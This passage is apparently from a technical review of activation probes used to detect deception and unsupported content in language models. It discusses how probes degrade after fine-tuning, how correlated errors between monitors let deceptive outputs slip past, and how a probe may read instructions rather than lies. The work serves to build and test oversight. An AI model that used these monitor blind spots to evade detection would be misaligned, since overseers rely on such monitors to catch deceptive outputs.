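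In *Grounding Probes*, the best probe did worse where unsupported material was rarer. Its F1 score was 0.763 on the full test, where about 35 percent of responses contained such material, but about 0.40 for two writers whose rate was near 10 percent. If precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall were equal in the full test, the lower rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.53. The rest of the drop suggests that these writers' errors were also harder to detect.

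A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier examines the 1,060 flagged outputs and flags 90 percent of the deceptive ones and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 63 deceptive outputs and about 50 honest ones, so 56 percent of its alarms would be correct. This assumes that the classifier and the probe don't tend to wrongly flag the same honest outputs.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining probes with prompted classifiers (language models asked to judge a text) gave the best accuracy with little computation. This work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse-detection probes in the company's public Gemini models. The paper also reports that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. New probe designs helped with length, but broad generalisation also required varied training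 data. The study covers misuse probes on one developer's models, so it shows that probes can be practical in a product, but not that a truth probe trained on one model would work on another.

### How probes age

A probe can stop working when a developer updates the model it monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3 percent of tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights lowered it by that much in 43 to 54 percent of tests, and about one in seven of these fine-tuning tests ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

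The damage varied with what the probe detected. The table combines all the updates, including quantization.

| Probe detects | Tests with a large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

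For high-stakes situations, a seemingly negligible change in AUROC came with a large loss of recall. The recall figures are rough because 1 percent of the harmless examples in a test set was only one or two prompts.

The information usually survived the update. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough to count as success. The probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. The same method is used to transfer probes between unrelated models, but the task is easier here because the two versions share most of their weights.

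None of Duan's probes detects truth. Du and colleagues' results suggest that truth probes can still work after ordinary instruction training, but Sturgeon and colleagues' results show that narrower fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction a long way. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that safety classifiers can fail badly when small artificial perturbations shift the representations they were trained on.

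Anchored probes may degrade less when a model is fine-tuned. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, then tested probes that had been trained earlier to detect unsafe prompts. Ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.04. But on the larger model, single-layer anchored probes lost up to 0.13, compared with at most 0.08 for ordinary ones, so the benefit may come from combining layers rather than from anchoring. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would be a fairer comparison.

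An observer's probe does not go out of date in this way when the writer changes, because the observer's weights stay the same. But it does depend on the observer's setup. In *Grounding Probes*, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the observer was accidentally run at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

### One shared blind spot or several separate ones

If models converge on the same representation of truth, a designer can validate one probe thoroughly and reuse it, with a lighter check on each model. But if the probe misses a kind of lie on one model, it may miss it on all of them. If models diverge, each needs its own probe and full validation, but the probes may fail in different cases.

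Suppose ten models are in use, and any monitor has a 5 percent chance of missing a particular kind of lie entirely. If all ten models share one monitor, there is a 5 percent chance that it misses the lie on all of them, and otherwise it misses it on none. If each model has its own monitor and the monitors fail independently, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one model is unprotected, but only about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten are. The expected number of unprotected models is one half in both cases.

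The safer arrangement depends on how the models are used. If one deceptive model could do serious harm alone, the shared monitor is safer, and it also takes less work to validate. If the models check each other's work, a failure that affects all of them is worse, because no protected model remains to catch the problem.

Separate monitors do not automatically fail independently. Suppose two monitors check the same output and each misses 30 percent of deceptive ones. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

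0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

If two monitors each miss 30 percent of deceptive outputs, 9 percent will get past both when their errors are independent, and 19.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Training both monitors on the same faulty labels would raise the correlation. So would a misconception that both models learned from the same web pages, and using a monitor from another developer would not help with that.

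Monitors with different designs can still complement each other. In *Grounding Probes*, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.894, and a detector trained to mark unsupported passages had 0.864. Averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.924. Both were trained on the same labelled responses, so at least some of their errors came from their design rather than the data. Before relying on a second monitor, a designer should count how often the two miss the same cases.

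### What to test on each new model

Knowing a new model's family and size is a poor substitute for testing the probe on that model. In Bakker and Louizos's safety experiments, probes transferred to another model averaged 0.849 within a family and 0.808 between families, and similarity in size made no difference. Scores for individual pairs varied far more. On BeaverTails, a probe transferred from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one transferred in the opposite direction scored 0.429, which is worse than guessing.

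Setting the threshold requires ordinary outputs from the new model, but almost no labels if deception is rare. When 1 percent of outputs are deceptive, a threshold that flags 10 percent of honest outputs will flag between 9.9 and 10.9 percent of all outputs, depending on how many deceptive ones it catches. The designer can therefore get a false alarm rate of about 10 percent by choosing the threshold that flags about 10 percent of a large unlabelled sample.

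Recall is much harder to measure because it requires known cases of deception. With 100 such cases, an estimate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. If 1 percent of outputs were deceptive, finding 100 cases would mean checking about 10,000 outputs. Most testers would therefore have to induce the model to lie. As in Nyoma's experiments, the probe might then detect the instruction rather than the lie, so the test also needs honest answers given under equally elaborate instructions.

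The test cases also have to separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it. They should include questions the model gets wrong, so that a probe that only detects the model's upcoming choice fails, and cases where the truth differs from the prescribed answer. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports a similar problem with predicting misbehaviour. Features inside a Llama model identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six pairings, a probe trained in one subject area and tested in another did no better than that guess.

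Finally, the tests should cover the prompts and text lengths that the monitor will be used on. When Bakker and Louizos shortened their trivia prompt, the AUROC of ordinary probes for the correct option fell by 0.11 on the models they were trained on, while that of carried probes changed by only about 0.01. We would expect this stability if carried probes mostly detect the model's upcoming choice, so they still need to be tested on questions the model gets wrong. Fine-tuning the model is a reason to repeat all of these tests, including those of an observer, because the updated model may make errors that are harder to recognise from the text.
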